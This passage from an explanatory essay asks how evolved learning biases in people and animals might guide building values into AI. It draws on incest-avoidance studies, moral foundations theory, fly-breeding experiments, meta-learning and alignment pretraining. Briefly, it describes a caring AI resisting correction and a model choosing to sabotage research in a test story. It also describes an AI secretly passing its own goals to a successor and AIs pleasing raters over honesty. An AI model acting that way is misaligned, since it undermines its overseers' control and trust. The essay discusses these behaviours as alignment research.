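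Two features of the test made the task easier. The table and the training text both came from Wikipedia, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when their statistics differ. Half of the test sequences spelled the word, and the detector's threshold depended on knowing that share. An accuracy of 99.9 per cent here means about 12 false alarms for every 10,000 sequences that don't spell the word. If only one in 10,000 sequences spelled it, the same threshold would produce about 12 false alarms for each real case. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but might miss the word more often.

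Training was also unreliable because most networks settled on a wrong assignment of pictures to letters that small adjustments could not improve. The researchers therefore trained 64 networks from different starting weights and kept the one with the lowest loss, which they could identify without labels.

A similar method for honesty would need stable relations between lies and other events. For example, a person says something false, others act on it, the truth comes out and trust declines. But honest mistakes often follow the same course, so a learner would need more detailed statistics to distinguish them from lies. A table of word pairs would also need nearly a billion entries for a vocabulary of 30,000 words, and Pickett and colleagues suggest using a pretrained language model instead. They also note that their network only detects a pattern. A designer would have to attach a reward to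 the detector to create a drive.

### Proposals for inborn social drives in AI

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called for AI systems with "maternal instincts". He argued that a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He also said he did not know how to achieve this technically.

The mechanisms described above suggest that, to learn to care about people, an AI would need simple detectors for signs of human need and would have to generalise from these signs to people's actual welfare. A detector for cute faces would also respond to puppies and dolls. Even if the generalisation succeeded, the AI would not necessarily be obedient. Mothers respond to their babies' needs but regularly overrule their wishes, and an AI that cared about people in this way might resist correction for people's own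 good.

Attention to people is easier to build in than concern for them. *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?* (Aru and Vicente, 2018) proposes giving AI agents an inborn sensitivity to other agents, modelled on infants' attention to faces, speech and hands. This could help an AI understand people without making it kind to them. In Aru and Vicente's own work, an agent competing for food, its only reward, learned to take account of what a dominant rival could see and used this skill to get more food for itself.

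Byrnes's approach aims at concern itself, but the human circuit he wants to understand produces spite as well as compassion. A designer could leave out the unwanted rewards if researchers can separate them from the rest. In the discussion of *6 reasons why alignment-is-hard discourse seems alien*, Byrnes says he isn't suggesting that an AI with Approval Reward is definitely a great plan. He attributes sociopathy largely to weak approval and sympathy rewards, and thinks the pursuit of dominance comes mainly from a different drive. If so, an AI could strongly want approval and still seek power for another reason.

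*Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) doubts that any inborn kindness would last. Minai argues that a generally intelligent agent needs drives of its own, including curiosity and self-preservation, and must keep learning throughout its life. Over time it could lose its "factory settings" for good behaviour, either gradually or by choice. Minai thinks the most we can expect is conduct like that of well-behaved people and trained animals. The worry about gradual loss fits the evidence that further training weakens a model's safeguards. Whether every capable agent needs a drive for self-preservation is less clear, since an agent can protect itself just because it has a task to finish.

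*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* reaches almost the opposite conclusion about present systems. Animals have inborn stand-ins for natural selection, such as the bitter taste that makes them spit out a berry before it can poison them. Language models have no such drives and take their goals from users, but they absorb human values from text. The paper therefore sees the main task as getting models to apply these values intelligently. If this is right, giving a model maternal instincts would add a motive where none exists now, and that could go wrong. But models without inborn drives can still behave badly. The models that Betley's group trained on insecure code gave harmful answers to people who had not asked for them.

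If a model has already learned about honesty from text, developers also have an advantage over genes. Turner's argument is about what a designer can specify before learning begins. After pretraining, developers can describe a value in words, choose examples of it and search the network for features that respond to it, as researchers have done with features for villainous characters. They still have to make sure that the feature represents honesty rather than, say, talk about honesty, and that the model acts on it.

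## Whether people acquire some moral values more readily than others

Rats quickly learn which tastes make them ill, and monkeys quickly learn to fear snakes, but these aversions are not moral values. The rejection of incest is the best-studied candidate for a moral value that people inherit a readiness to acquire.

### Growing up together

In 1891 the Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together from early childhood later feel a sexual aversion to one another. Children who grow up together are usually siblings, and inbreeding harms offspring, so this aversion would help people avoid inbreeding without having to recognise their relatives. As in imprinting, early exposure alone would be enough, but it would produce aversion instead of attraction. The aversion should also develop between unrelated children who grow up together, as many did in Taiwan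 and Israel.

Until the mid-twentieth century, many families in northern Taiwan adopted a baby girl and raised her to marry their son. Wolf's *Reformulating (Yet Again) the Incest Avoidance Problem* compares these "minor marriages" with "major marriages", in which the couple usually met on their wedding day. Wolf reconstructed more than 20,000 marriages from the Japanese colonial government's household registers. Women who joined their future husband's household early had 40 per cent lower fertility than women in major marriages and were three times as likely to divorce. Within minor marriages, the effect depended on the girl's age when she first met the boy.

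| Wife's age when the couple first met | Births per 1,000 years of marriage | The same, adjusted for divorce |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 185 | 122 |
| 3 | 229 | 167 |
| 6 | 235 | 194 |
| 9 | 266 | 248 |

The adjustment subtracts five births for every divorce, Wolf's rough estimate of the children each couple would otherwise have had. Wolf concludes that living together at any time before age ten reduces attraction, most strongly before age three. The effect depends on the age of the younger partner. In the few marriages where the girl was already in the household when her husband was born, fertility was almost as low as in marriages where the girl was the baby when the two began living together.

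*The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim* (Shor, 2015) collects other explanations. Families often treated the adopted girls harshly and favoured the sons, so a wife might resent her husband. People looked down on minor marriages. The children also grew up as brother and sister and, on one account, were told otherwise only around the time of the wedding, so marrying meant breaking a taboo they already held. Low status can't explain the differences in the table, because it applied to every minor marriage. Harsh treatment could, since a girl who arrived as a baby had more years of it. But Wolf found less sign of aversion when the husband was at least eight years older, although those girls had also arrived as babies. A boy that age was already at school and would not have played much with an infant.

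The effect is also partial. Shor and Simchai (2009) point out in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion* that couples in minor marriages still had more than four children on average.

In Israel's kibbutzim, which are rural collective communities, children used to live day and night in small groups of about the same age and saw their parents for a few hours each afternoon. The anthropologist Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people who had grown up this way. Only 14 (0.5 per cent) were between members of the same group, whereas Shepher expected about 4 per cent for small groups. None of those 14 couples had spent all of their first six years together. But Hartung later reanalysed the data and found that the rate was close to what one would expect, given how many other partners were available. Almost everyone also met other people during army service after school.

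Marriage is a poor measure of attraction, so Shor and Simchai asked 60 people from 22 kibbutzim how they had felt about the peers they grew up with. Just over half had been attracted to at least one of them, 43 per cent had been indifferent, and only two described an aversion. Yet only three had had a full sexual relationship with a peer. Half of the 60 mentioned not wanting to harm the group's unity, and about a third mentioned negative messages about such relationships.

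These interviews count against a general aversion, but not against a weaker effect. Each person had about six peers of the opposite sex, and someone drawn to one of them may still have been less attracted to these peers overall than to outsiders. Shor concedes that the interviews included no such comparison. In a 2012 survey of 49 people from kibbutzim, Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel found that men were less attracted to the women they had lived with for longer, as Westermarck would predict, but women were more attracted to the men they had lived with for longer. The steady trend in Taiwan is therefore much better evidence for Westermarck than the kibbutz marriages are.

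### From aversion to condemnation

Losing interest in something is different from thinking it wrong. Seligman came to dislike sauce béarnaise, but presumably didn't think it was wrong for other people to eat it. Westermarck thought the moral rule against incest grew out of the common aversion to it, but evidence for the aversion does not establish that the rule came from it.

*Does morality have a biological basis?* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2003) found that the longer people had lived with a sibling, the more strongly they opposed incest, even if the two were not genetically related. People's beliefs about whether they were related made no difference once the researchers accounted for time lived together. This suggests that experience can set the strength of a moral judgement without anyone teaching it. However, families that keep children together for longer may also differ in what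 they teach.

The kibbutz survey shows how much the incest taboo matters. Respondents rated sex between a brother and sister 3.76 on average and sex between two kibbutz classmates 8.86, on a scale from 1 (most wrong) to 10 (least wrong). They had spent far more of their childhood with classmates than with siblings, so Shor attributes the difference to the taboo, which was as strong in the kibbutzim as elsewhere. Shared childhood may still have had some influence, since respondents who had lived longer with opposite-sex peers judged sex between peers more harshly.

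Taiwan is a harder case for Westermarck's second claim. When Wolf began fieldwork there in the late 1950s, nearly half of the women over thirty had entered minor marriages. Many mothers must have known from experience what these marriages were like, yet families kept arranging them. Even a widespread aversion evidently does not produce a moral rule by itself.

### Moral foundations theory

In *Intuitive Ethics* (2004), Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph made the much broader claim that people inherit a readiness to feel approval or disapproval at certain patterns in social life. They based this explicitly on prepared learning. Their original list was suffering, hierarchy, reciprocity and purity. Later versions of what became *moral foundations theory* usually have five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

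On this view, children learn the rules of a religion or a code of honour from their culture, but they learn a rule more easily if it engages one of the foundations, much as Mineka's monkeys learned to fear snakes but not flowers. Cultures differ because they build more on some foundations than on others.

Most tests of the theory have used questionnaires. Jesse Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek reported in 2009 that American liberals relied mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives gave the five foundations more equal weight. In 2011 Graham's group analysed answers from more than 34,000 people and found that a model with five factors fit the answers better than models with fewer. This is evidence that adults' moral concerns fall into clusters, but it doesn't show how easily anyone acquired them. To compare moral rules on Seligman's scale, researchers could teach children two unfamiliar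 rules, such as a rule against taking more than a fair share and a rule against eating with the left hand. The children would hear each rule equally often, with equal disapproval for breaking it, and the researchers would count how many lessons the children needed to learn each rule.

Twin studies are of limited use here because heritability concerns differences between people. Genes give people two legs, but they account for very little of the variation in how many legs people have. A readiness that everyone shared could likewise have a heritability near zero. The studies' findings also conflict. Kevin Smith and colleagues reported in 2017 that people's scores on the foundations varied a good deal over time and showed little sign of being heritable, while Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates later found strong heritability.

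The philosophers Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland objected in 2011 that moral foundations theory's claims about innateness had too little support from genetics and neuroscience. Haidt's group responded with criteria that a foundation should meet, including evidence of preparedness. The psychologist Kurt Gray offers a simpler rival theory, that all moral judgements depend on perceived harm. For example, people who condemn an apparently harmless impure act usually believe that it hurts someone. If Gray is right, people may need to inherit only a readiness to condemn whatever seems to make a victim suffer.

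### Infants, helpers and hinderers

An inborn moral bias might appear before children have had much teaching. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden character with eyes, which tried and failed to climb a hill. A second character then pushed it up, and a third pushed it down. When the infants could reach for either the helper or the hinderer, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper.

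Damian Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top, which might have made the helper more attractive. In their 2012 experiment, infants preferred the hinderer when the climber bounced at the bottom instead. Hamlin answered that Scarf's climber had not looked towards the top of the hill, so the infants may not have understood what it was trying to do.

*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025, published online in 2024) reports a much larger test, which did not find that infants prefer helpers. Thirty-seven laboratories tested 1,018 infants between 5.5 and 10.5 months old and included 567 in the analysis. The helper was chosen by 49.34 per cent of infants. In a comparison condition, the characters pushed an inanimate object, and 55.85 per cent of infants chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from chance.

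About 300 infants saw the helper and hinderer, giving a margin of error of roughly six percentage points. That is small enough to distinguish even a two-to-one preference from an even split, and in the original experiment 93 per cent of infants chose the helper. The laboratories excluded almost half of the infants they tested, and infants may still prefer helpers in other scenes, such as one where a puppet struggles to open a box. But the hill experiment no longer supports the idea that people begin life with a preference for kindness.

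### A starting point for value learning

*Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) proposes using knowledge of inherited motives to help AI systems learn what people value, through methods such as *inverse reinforcement learning*. In this method, a system observes someone's choices and infers which goals would explain them. It has to start with some assumption about what those goals might be.

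Sarma and Hay informally divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition and several millennia of culture, and suggest starting with the mammalian part. For that part, they use the seven emotional systems that the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven described as shared by mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. In one of their examples, a household robot correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious and cooks it. A robot that already expected attachment to matter to people would need much less observation to guess why the family keeps the pet, and would make fewer harmful mistakes while learning.

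The proposal depends on shared motives explaining enough of what people value to narrow the search. The Westermarck effect gives this some support because it may influence people's feelings in very different societies. But a system given only information about this effect would not have predicted that Taiwanese families arranged marriages in spite of it. Moral foundations theory would provide more starting assumptions if someone showed that children learn those values more easily than others.

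In *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018) call poor reproducibility in biology and psychology a key obstacle and recommend replicating the most important studies first. The failure of the helper experiment is a good reason to do so. But any accurate summary of what people want would help as a set of starting assumptions, whether or not the values are inborn, and a language model gets something like one from its pretraining text.

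Sarma and Hay mostly discuss what an AI should assume about people, but in one thought experiment they build the AI around a mammalian goal structure. Building an AI this way would be a much riskier use of Panksepp's list, which includes rage and fear.

### Kindness as an accident

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, reach a far more pessimistic conclusion in *Human Values Are Contingent*, on the If Anyone Builds It website. They guess that our ancestors had to predict one another's behaviour and found it easiest to use their own brains as a model. Our ancestors imagined being the other individual and came to feel some of what they imagined, which would explain why people wince when a rock lands on someone else's toe. In their account, friendship, romantic love and family love then blurred into a general kindness.

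An AI in training can't take this shortcut, because it doesn't start with a brain like a human's and has to learn about people as something unlike itself. Accidents of culture also shaped human values. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the belief in the equality of souls before God played an important part in ending slavery, and they are not confident that people would have come to value everyone equally without it. They also reject the idea of raising an AI like a child, because human culture worked by acting on human brains.

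This argument works only if human kindness depends on inherited mechanisms and AI training has no other way to produce it. A reliable preference for helpers among six-month-olds would have supported the idea that kindness is partly inherited. Without that evidence, children may learn more of their kindness from the people around them, and perhaps an AI could too. The Westermarck effect fits the argument better because this human feeling depends on a kind of childhood no AI has.

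The emotional systems that mammals share are not evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares. Mammals probably inherited these systems from common ancestors, so the capacity for care found in thousands of species may come from a single evolutionary accident.

Studies of people can't establish whether AI training could produce kindness in another way. A value may have arisen by accident and still be easy to learn once people have written about it. Children today can learn that everyone has equal worth without repeating the history that led to the idea, although they learn it with human brains. A language model can learn to describe kindness and predict what a kind person would do from the same writing. This is enough for the starting point Sarma and Hay want, but Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of it and still deny that the model would be kind.

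## How selection produces learning biases, and how designers can copy it

Biologists have produced learning biases in animals on purpose. They control which animals breed, and after dozens of generations they test what the descendants learn easily. Engineers can do much the same in software by using one program to adjust how another learns.

### When learning pays

Suppose a female fruit fly can lay her eggs on orange or pineapple, and one of them is bad for her offspring. The biologists Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens described this kind of situation with two quantities. *Fixity* is how often the same fruit is the better choice from one generation to the next, and *reliability* is how often a fly's own experience indicates the better fruit. If orange is better in 70 per cent of generations, a fly born with a preference for orange chooses well 70 per cent of the time. A fly that relies on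 experience does better if her experience is 90 per cent reliable, and worse if it is 60 per cent reliable. Learning should therefore evolve when reliability exceeds fixity by enough to outweigh the drawbacks of learning. For her doctoral thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), Dunlap bred flies for 30 generations and found that the two quantities together determined whether learning evolved.

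A prepared association is useful when the dangerous items change but the kind of cue that signals them does not. A rat can't inherit a list of poisons that is accurate everywhere, but a readiness to associate illness with taste stays useful even when the tastes are new.

The size of the advantage depends on how much the cues differ in reliability. Suppose odour always shows which of two sites is bad, while colour is right only half the time. A fly that learns only from odour always chooses the good site. A fly that learns equally from both, and picks at random when they disagree, chooses the good site 75 per cent of the time.

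### Breeding flies that learn faster

*Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003) describes an experiment that Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki first published in 2002. In each generation, 150 flies from each of eight populations could lay eggs on orange or pineapple jelly during three three-hour periods. In the first period, one jelly contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid. Neither jelly contained quinine in the later periods, but the researchers bred the next generation only from eggs laid in the last period on the jelly that had been quinine-free in the first. The jelly with quinine alternated between generations, so an inborn preference for one fruit did not help for long. Eight control populations went through the same routine without quinine.

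From about the fifteenth generation, the selected flies consistently avoided the fruit that had been bitter hours earlier. In later tests, a single 45-minute session with quinine shifted where they laid their eggs, whereas control flies needed three sessions with pineapple or five with orange. After seven sessions, the two groups avoided the bitter fruit equally. Selection had reduced the amount of input the flies needed, which is what Seligman's scale measures, without raising the level of avoidance they finally reached. The selected flies also remembered longer, still avoiding the fruit three hours after training, while the control flies no longer did so after two.

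The selected flies also learned better with apple and tomato, so the improvement was not specific to orange and pineapple. It also had drawbacks. The selected flies' larvae competed less well than the control larvae, and flies that had to learn something every day laid fewer eggs than flies that did not.

### Breeding flies that favour one cue

Mery and Kawecki made learning useful without making one kind of cue more useful than another. Dunlap and Stephens added that difference in an experiment published in 2014. According to the University of Missouri–St. Louis (UMSL, 2014), they treated the reliability of the link between stimulus, action and consequence as the key variable.

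*"Prepared learning" in bats* (2016), a blog post by a bat researcher, describes an experiment with flies in four artificial worlds, with ten populations in each. The flies chose between two egg-laying sites that differed in colour and smell, after an experience in which one site had contained quinine. Eggs laid on the bad site did not survive. In one world, colour always indicated the bad site and smell was half as reliable. In another, it was the reverse. In the third, both cues were reliable, and in the fourth, both were unreliable.

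After 40 generations, flies from the world with reliable odours had become better at learning to link quinine with an odour and worse at learning to link it with a colour. Flies from the world with reliable colours learned better about colour than about odour. Because the researchers set the reliabilities, the experiment is much more direct evidence for the evolutionary explanation of preparedness than a comparison between species. Lotem and Halpern cite the experiment alongside Garcia's rats as evidence that selection tunes learning mechanisms to particular kinds of input.

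The fly experiment does not fully reproduce Garcia's result. Quinine was the only outcome, so the flies may have become more attentive to odours whatever they predicted. To test this, researchers could breed flies where odour predicts quinine and colour predicts a shock. If selection can tune each pair separately, the same flies should learn those two pairs quickly and the crossed pairs, odour with shock and colour with quinine, slowly.

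Wild bats show similar differences. *"Prepared learning" in bats* reports that the flower-feeding bat *Glossophaga soricina* can learn the location of food at once, which makes sense because flowers stay put. But when the food was always behind one of two shapes and the shapes swapped sides, the bats needed more than 5,000 trials to choose correctly 85 per cent of the time, and they lost what they had learned when tested in another room. A Natterer's bat, which hunts insects, went looking for food in a round bowl after falling into it when it was full of mealworms. Offered the same bowl empty and a square one full of live mealworms, it attacked the round bowl 20 times and the square one twice. That was a single animal, but four others of its species later learned shapes easily too. The two species differ in many ways besides diet, so the flies remain the better test of the cause.

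### When a mistake can be fatal

A fly that tastes quinine can try again, but an animal may not survive its first meeting with a predator. Lindström, Selbing and Olsson (2016), in *Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments*, simulated 100 agents that repeatedly chose among ten options with different rewards. Up to seven of the options were dangerous and killed the agent half the time. Each agent learned the value of the options by a version of Rescorla and Wagner's rule, and also inherited a preference for or against each one. The two added up:

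probability of choosing an option ∝ e^(learned value + inherited preference)

For example, if two options have the same learned value and one has an inherited preference of −2, the agent chooses that one 12 per cent of the time. A learned advantage of 2 points would cancel the bias, and at the simulation's learning rate, one good reward could be enough to produce that advantage.

Other genes determined whether an agent learned by watching another agent, adopted its parent's learned values, or did both. In most of the dangerous environments, inherited preferences evolved alongside social learning. These preferences sharply reduced deaths, but agents collected less reward because they tried fewer options. Learning only from parents protected agents poorly, because an agent that discovered a fatal option died before it could pass on the knowledge. Agents that also watched others could learn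 about the danger and pass that knowledge to their offspring. When the dangerous options could change, this combination of watching others and learning from parents dominated, and inherited preferences contributed little.

Lindström and colleagues call the inherited preferences preparedness, but on Seligman's scale they are closer to instincts, because they affect an agent's choices before it has learned anything. All the agents had the same learning rate, so the simulation shows when an inherited preference is a net advantage, but not whether faster learning about danger would have evolved.

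### How learning can guide evolution

In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin and others suggested that learning could speed up the evolution of instincts. In this *Baldwin effect*, animals that can learn a useful behaviour survive, and selection then favours descendants that have to learn less of it. The effect does not require animals to inherit what their parents learned.

Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan built a simple simulation of the idea in 1987. Each organism had 20 switches, and only one of the roughly one million possible combinations brought any benefit. Genes fixed some switches correctly and others wrongly, and left about half open to learning. An organism could try up to 1,000 random combinations of its open switches, and the sooner it found the right one, the more offspring it had.

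Learning lets selection favour organisms that are close to the solution. Without it, an organism with 19 correct switches does no better than one with none. An organism that can learn, and has ten correct switches and ten open ones, has only 1,024 combinations to search, so it has about a 62 per cent chance of success. One with 15 correct switches and five open ones has 32 combinations and will almost certainly succeed early. In the simulation, wrong switches disappeared and correct ones spread, but many switches stayed open because fixing the last few saves very little time.

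The model has a single isolated solution, the case where learning helps most. Mery cites later models with more general assumptions, in which learning sped up evolution only under highly restricted conditions. Learning can also slow evolution, because if every fly quickly learns to avoid the bad fruit, a fly with a helpful inborn preference has little advantage over one without it. Mery found both effects in further experiments. He proposed that learning speeds up the evolution of an inborn response when it increases the differences in reproductive success that selection acts on, and slows that evolution when it reduces them. Learning ability also improved when the better fruit never changed, which the simple comparison of reliability and fixity would not predict.

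### An outer loop that tunes an inner loop

In the fly experiments, each individual learns during its life, and selection changes how later generations learn. A computer can do the same with two loops. The inner loop trains a learner on a task, and the outer loop adjusts what the learner starts with, based on how well the training went.

The outer loop can adjust the reward. In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures in a world with food, obstacles and predators. Each creature inherited a network that rated its situation as good or bad. The creature learned how to act from these ratings, since the world gave no rewards. At first the ratings were mostly useless, so some creatures learned to run towards predators. Selection then removed the lineages whose ratings led them to learn the wrong behaviour.

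Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto later searched systematically for the best reward function for an agent whose success they measured by how much it ate. The best reward functions rewarded more than eating. In one test, boxes contained food only in the second half of the agent's life, and the best reward function got agents into the habit of opening boxes before there was any food inside. A reward that differs from the designer's goal can therefore serve that goal better than rewarding it directly, provided the search covers the conditions the agent will face.

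The outer loop can also adjust a network's starting weights. The best-known method is *model-agnostic meta-learning* (MAML), which Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017. It looks for starting weights *w* that minimise

average over tasks of [error on new examples, after brief training from w on a few examples]

Each update begins with a task chosen at random. The algorithm makes a copy of the network, trains the copy on a few examples, and tests it on others from the same task. It then changes the original:

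copy = w − inner step × slope of the training error at w

new w = w − outer step × slope of the copy's test error with respect to w

The second line differs from ordinary training because it measures how a change in the starting point would have affected the copy after its training. For example, a network might have a single weight, now at 2, and a task whose ideal weight is 10, with the squared distance from 10 as the error. With an inner step of 0.1, the copy moves to 3.6. A slightly higher start would have brought it closer to 10, so with an outer step of 0.05 the original moves from 2 to about 2.5. If half the tasks need a weight of 10 and half need 6, the start settles near 8, close to both. Because a large network has many more weights, it may have a start from which different examples lead quickly to quite different solutions.

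TAR, the defence against tampering, uses the same two loops with the opposite aim. So in principle a designer can use one technique to make some things easy for a network to learn and others hard, although TAR has not held up well in independent tests.

### Copying a chosen prior into a network

Meta-learning gives a network whatever bias suits the tasks in the outer loop, so a designer can choose the bias by choosing the tasks. McCoy and Griffiths did this for language in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025).

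They wanted the network to have a bias toward simple rules. They started with a probabilistic model that builds artificial languages from a few basic operations, such as "one or more copies of", and gives languages with short definitions a higher probability. Applied to AB, this operation gives the language AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. They drew thousands of languages from this model and used each as a task for MAML. The network was an LSTM, an older type of language network that reads one symbol at a time. The method worked less well with transformers, the type behind current language models.

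McCoy and Griffiths then tested the network on 56 languages it had never seen, measuring how well its most probable strings matched the most common strings of each language. It needed almost as few examples as a Bayesian program that searches explicitly for rules, while an otherwise identical network with ordinary starting weights needed about ten times as many examples. The network never took more than two and a half minutes to learn a language, whereas the Bayesian program took between a minute and seven days. The network could also learn from 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to their children, far more than the Bayesian program could handle, and it handled recursion and priming in English better than a standard network.

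Whether the network acquired a prior is disputed. In August 2026, Well, Tarshish and colleagues argued in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* that it had only acquired a good starting point. A Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data throughout learning, but once McCoy and Griffiths's network starts training on a new language, it only minimises its prediction error. Reading the same ten strings fifty times gives a Bayesian learner no more evidence than reading them once, while a network changes its weights on every pass.

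The original experiments had stopped after 6 to 15 passes through the small training sets. When Well and colleagues continued to about 55 passes, the network kept improving on its training strings but got worse on new ones. This was clearest in languages with many possible strings, where memorising the examples helps least.

They also questioned the scoring, which considered only the 25 most frequent strings. In one language, every string is some number *n* of As followed by the same number of Bs, so a learner that has found the rule should know where a string of any length ends.

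| Strings in training | Largest n in training | Largest n at which the network predicted the end correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 45 |

The Bayesian program learned the rule itself and would be correct for strings of any length. The network generalized far beyond its training strings after only ten examples, so its starting point evidently helped, but ten thousand times as much data did not bring it closer to the rule. Well and colleagues tested one of the 40 published networks and expect the others to behave similarly.

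Good initial weights may be enough for a model to acquire a value from few examples, but they do much less to make the value last, since further training can change them. These experiments did not involve values. To apply the method to a value, a designer would need a large supply of tasks that express it, and nobody has a short list of operations that generates cases of honesty the way McCoy and Griffiths's model generates languages. Pretraining text is another, far larger source of bias.

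### What evolution corresponds to

In meta-learning, the outer loop resembles evolution and the inner loop resembles an animal's lifetime. Most AI models have no such outer loop, so researchers disagree about where evolution belongs in the comparison. The answer matters for an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Natural selection favoured *inclusive genetic fitness*, roughly an individual's success in passing on its genes directly and through relatives, but people don't make this their goal. Yudkowsky concludes that training an AI hard on an exact objective will not by itself make the AI pursue it.

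Pope (2022) replies in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* that this compares the wrong things. Evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, by acting on genes. Genes shape the brain's learning process and its sources of reward, and each person's values then develop through experience. AI training adjusts the network that does the thinking, as learning does in a brain. A genome also has very few parameters compared with a brain or a large network. On this view, the best guide to how training shapes an AI's values is how rewards and experience shape a person's.

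Pope adds that human learning provides better evidence. Billions of people have grown up with somewhat different brains and surroundings, and researchers can study them now, whereas the human species evolved once, under conditions nobody knows in detail. Evolution also could not have produced the goal in Yudkowsky's example, because no early human had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness. None could value it, and selection can't favour a trait that nobody has. Pope gave evolution only 4 per cent of the weight in predictions about advanced AI.

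A reader objected that if evolution counts for so little, a snake with human intelligence that grew up among people should end up with almost human values. Pope agreed that it would not, because its reward circuits would differ from a person's. He explained that the 4 per cent measured how useful evolution is as evidence, not how much it contributes to values. In AI, then, whoever chooses the network's design, reward and data plays evolution's role. Another reader compared the genome to hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before training starts.

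This seems right for how to build in a bias, though learning within a human lifetime is the closer match for what a model will learn from a given reward. But human learning is incomplete evidence too. One commenter pointed out that people differ little in ability compared with the range that evolution has covered, so human learning may reveal little about a system far more capable than its designers. Another thought that the comparison should include the values of other animals.

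Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argues that passing on genes is a poor target for learning because the results come late or after death, while food, sex, love and revenge bring frequent feedback within a lifetime. An agent that evolution built should therefore expect to have values that are easy to learn, and Belrose infers that aligning an AI should be easy as well.

Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, sees the same facts as a warning. Dai argues that if evolution produced imperfect stand-ins because the real target was too hard, the lesson is to choose a target that is easy enough to reach. Evolution also had millions or billions of attempts, with little risk that one failure would ruin everything. Dai adds that some people care about the very distant future, from which they get no feedback. Belrose answers that such goals took thousands of years of culture to develop, and that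 developers can train an AI to imitate the thinking that leads to them. This is a fair answer about long-term goals, but it doesn't resolve Dai's main worry. A value that is easy to learn may be only a stand-in for the one the developer wants. For example, an AI may learn to please its raters instead of learning to be honest.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks that AI developers should study how evolution aligned brains with genes, much as engineers borrow designs from plants and animals. In this comparison, genes correspond to people who build an AI more capable than themselves. Miller stresses that evolution gave animals many separate and often conflicting motives, such as feeding, mating and avoiding predators, rather than one general goal. A brain that tried to maximise its overall fitness would have to rely on poor clues about the distant future. It would learn too slowly, and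 other animals could easily manipulate it.

Miller also criticises theories like Pope's for treating the mind as nearly a blank slate with a few simple rewards. Pope rejects that description because genes influence which values people form in various ways. In practice, they disagree about how many rewards a designer would have to specify, and Miller thinks it would be a great many.

Copying what selection produced is also easier than copying selection itself. According to Miller, reward circuits improved only because animals with bad ones died, and almost all vertebrate species go extinct within a million years. Developers can make most of their mistakes in simulations and small models, as Ackley and Littman did, but they would still have to find out whether a reward that works there also works in a much more capable system.

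## Training language models so that chosen values are learned readily

Developers can't breed language models for dozens of generations, but they do choose the pretraining text before they train a model's behaviour. That text contains a huge number of human and machine characters and the reasons they give for their actions. Fine-tuning then makes the model more likely to act like some of these characters and less likely to act like others.

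On this view, the text supplies a repertoire and later training selects from it. The text also matters wherever later training gives the model no guidance. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on a story in which an AI could sabotage cancer research. The model chose sabotage more often when the AI in the story was not named Claude. Apparently, Anthropic's safety training had shaped a character called Claude, and when the model played a different AI, it relied on what it had learned from text about AIs, much of it probably science fiction.

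In 2023 Tomek Korbak and colleagues built human preferences into pretraining by putting a marker in front of each piece of text to show whether a scoring program rated it good or bad. The models learned from both kinds, and users could later get the good kind by starting with its marker. The researchers measured how often the finished models wrote unwanted text, which doesn't show whether the models had become quicker to learn anything.

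### Having a value and being ready to learn it

A model that prefers honest conduct before fine-tuning has something like an instinct, whereas a readiness to learn honesty would show only during later training.

Two models can behave alike before fine-tuning and still differ in how readily they learn a value. Suppose both learn by updating the odds of each disposition, and neither ever seems to volunteer that a test has failed. The odds against a disposition to report such failures are 99 to 1 in the first model and 99,999 to 1 in the second. If each training example favours the disposition by 3 to 1, it becomes more likely than not after 5 examples in the first model and after 11 in the second. A short test before fine-tuning could easily miss this difference, and a test after a thousand examples would miss it too, because both models would then report their failures. To find it, researchers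 have to give both models the same examples and check their behaviour during training.

### Documents about well-behaved AIs

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, whose training text differed in what it said about AI. One was trained on 550 billion tokens of ordinary text, and another on text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI and of sinister non-human minds. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These documents took forms such as news articles, research papers and film plots. Each described an AI choosing an action in a high-stakes situation and explained why it had rejected the alternative. The AI chose the good action in the documents for one model and the bad action in those for the other.

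The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the AI's own goals. The researchers wrote documents about situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios and held back the other 1,503, which came from textbook material.

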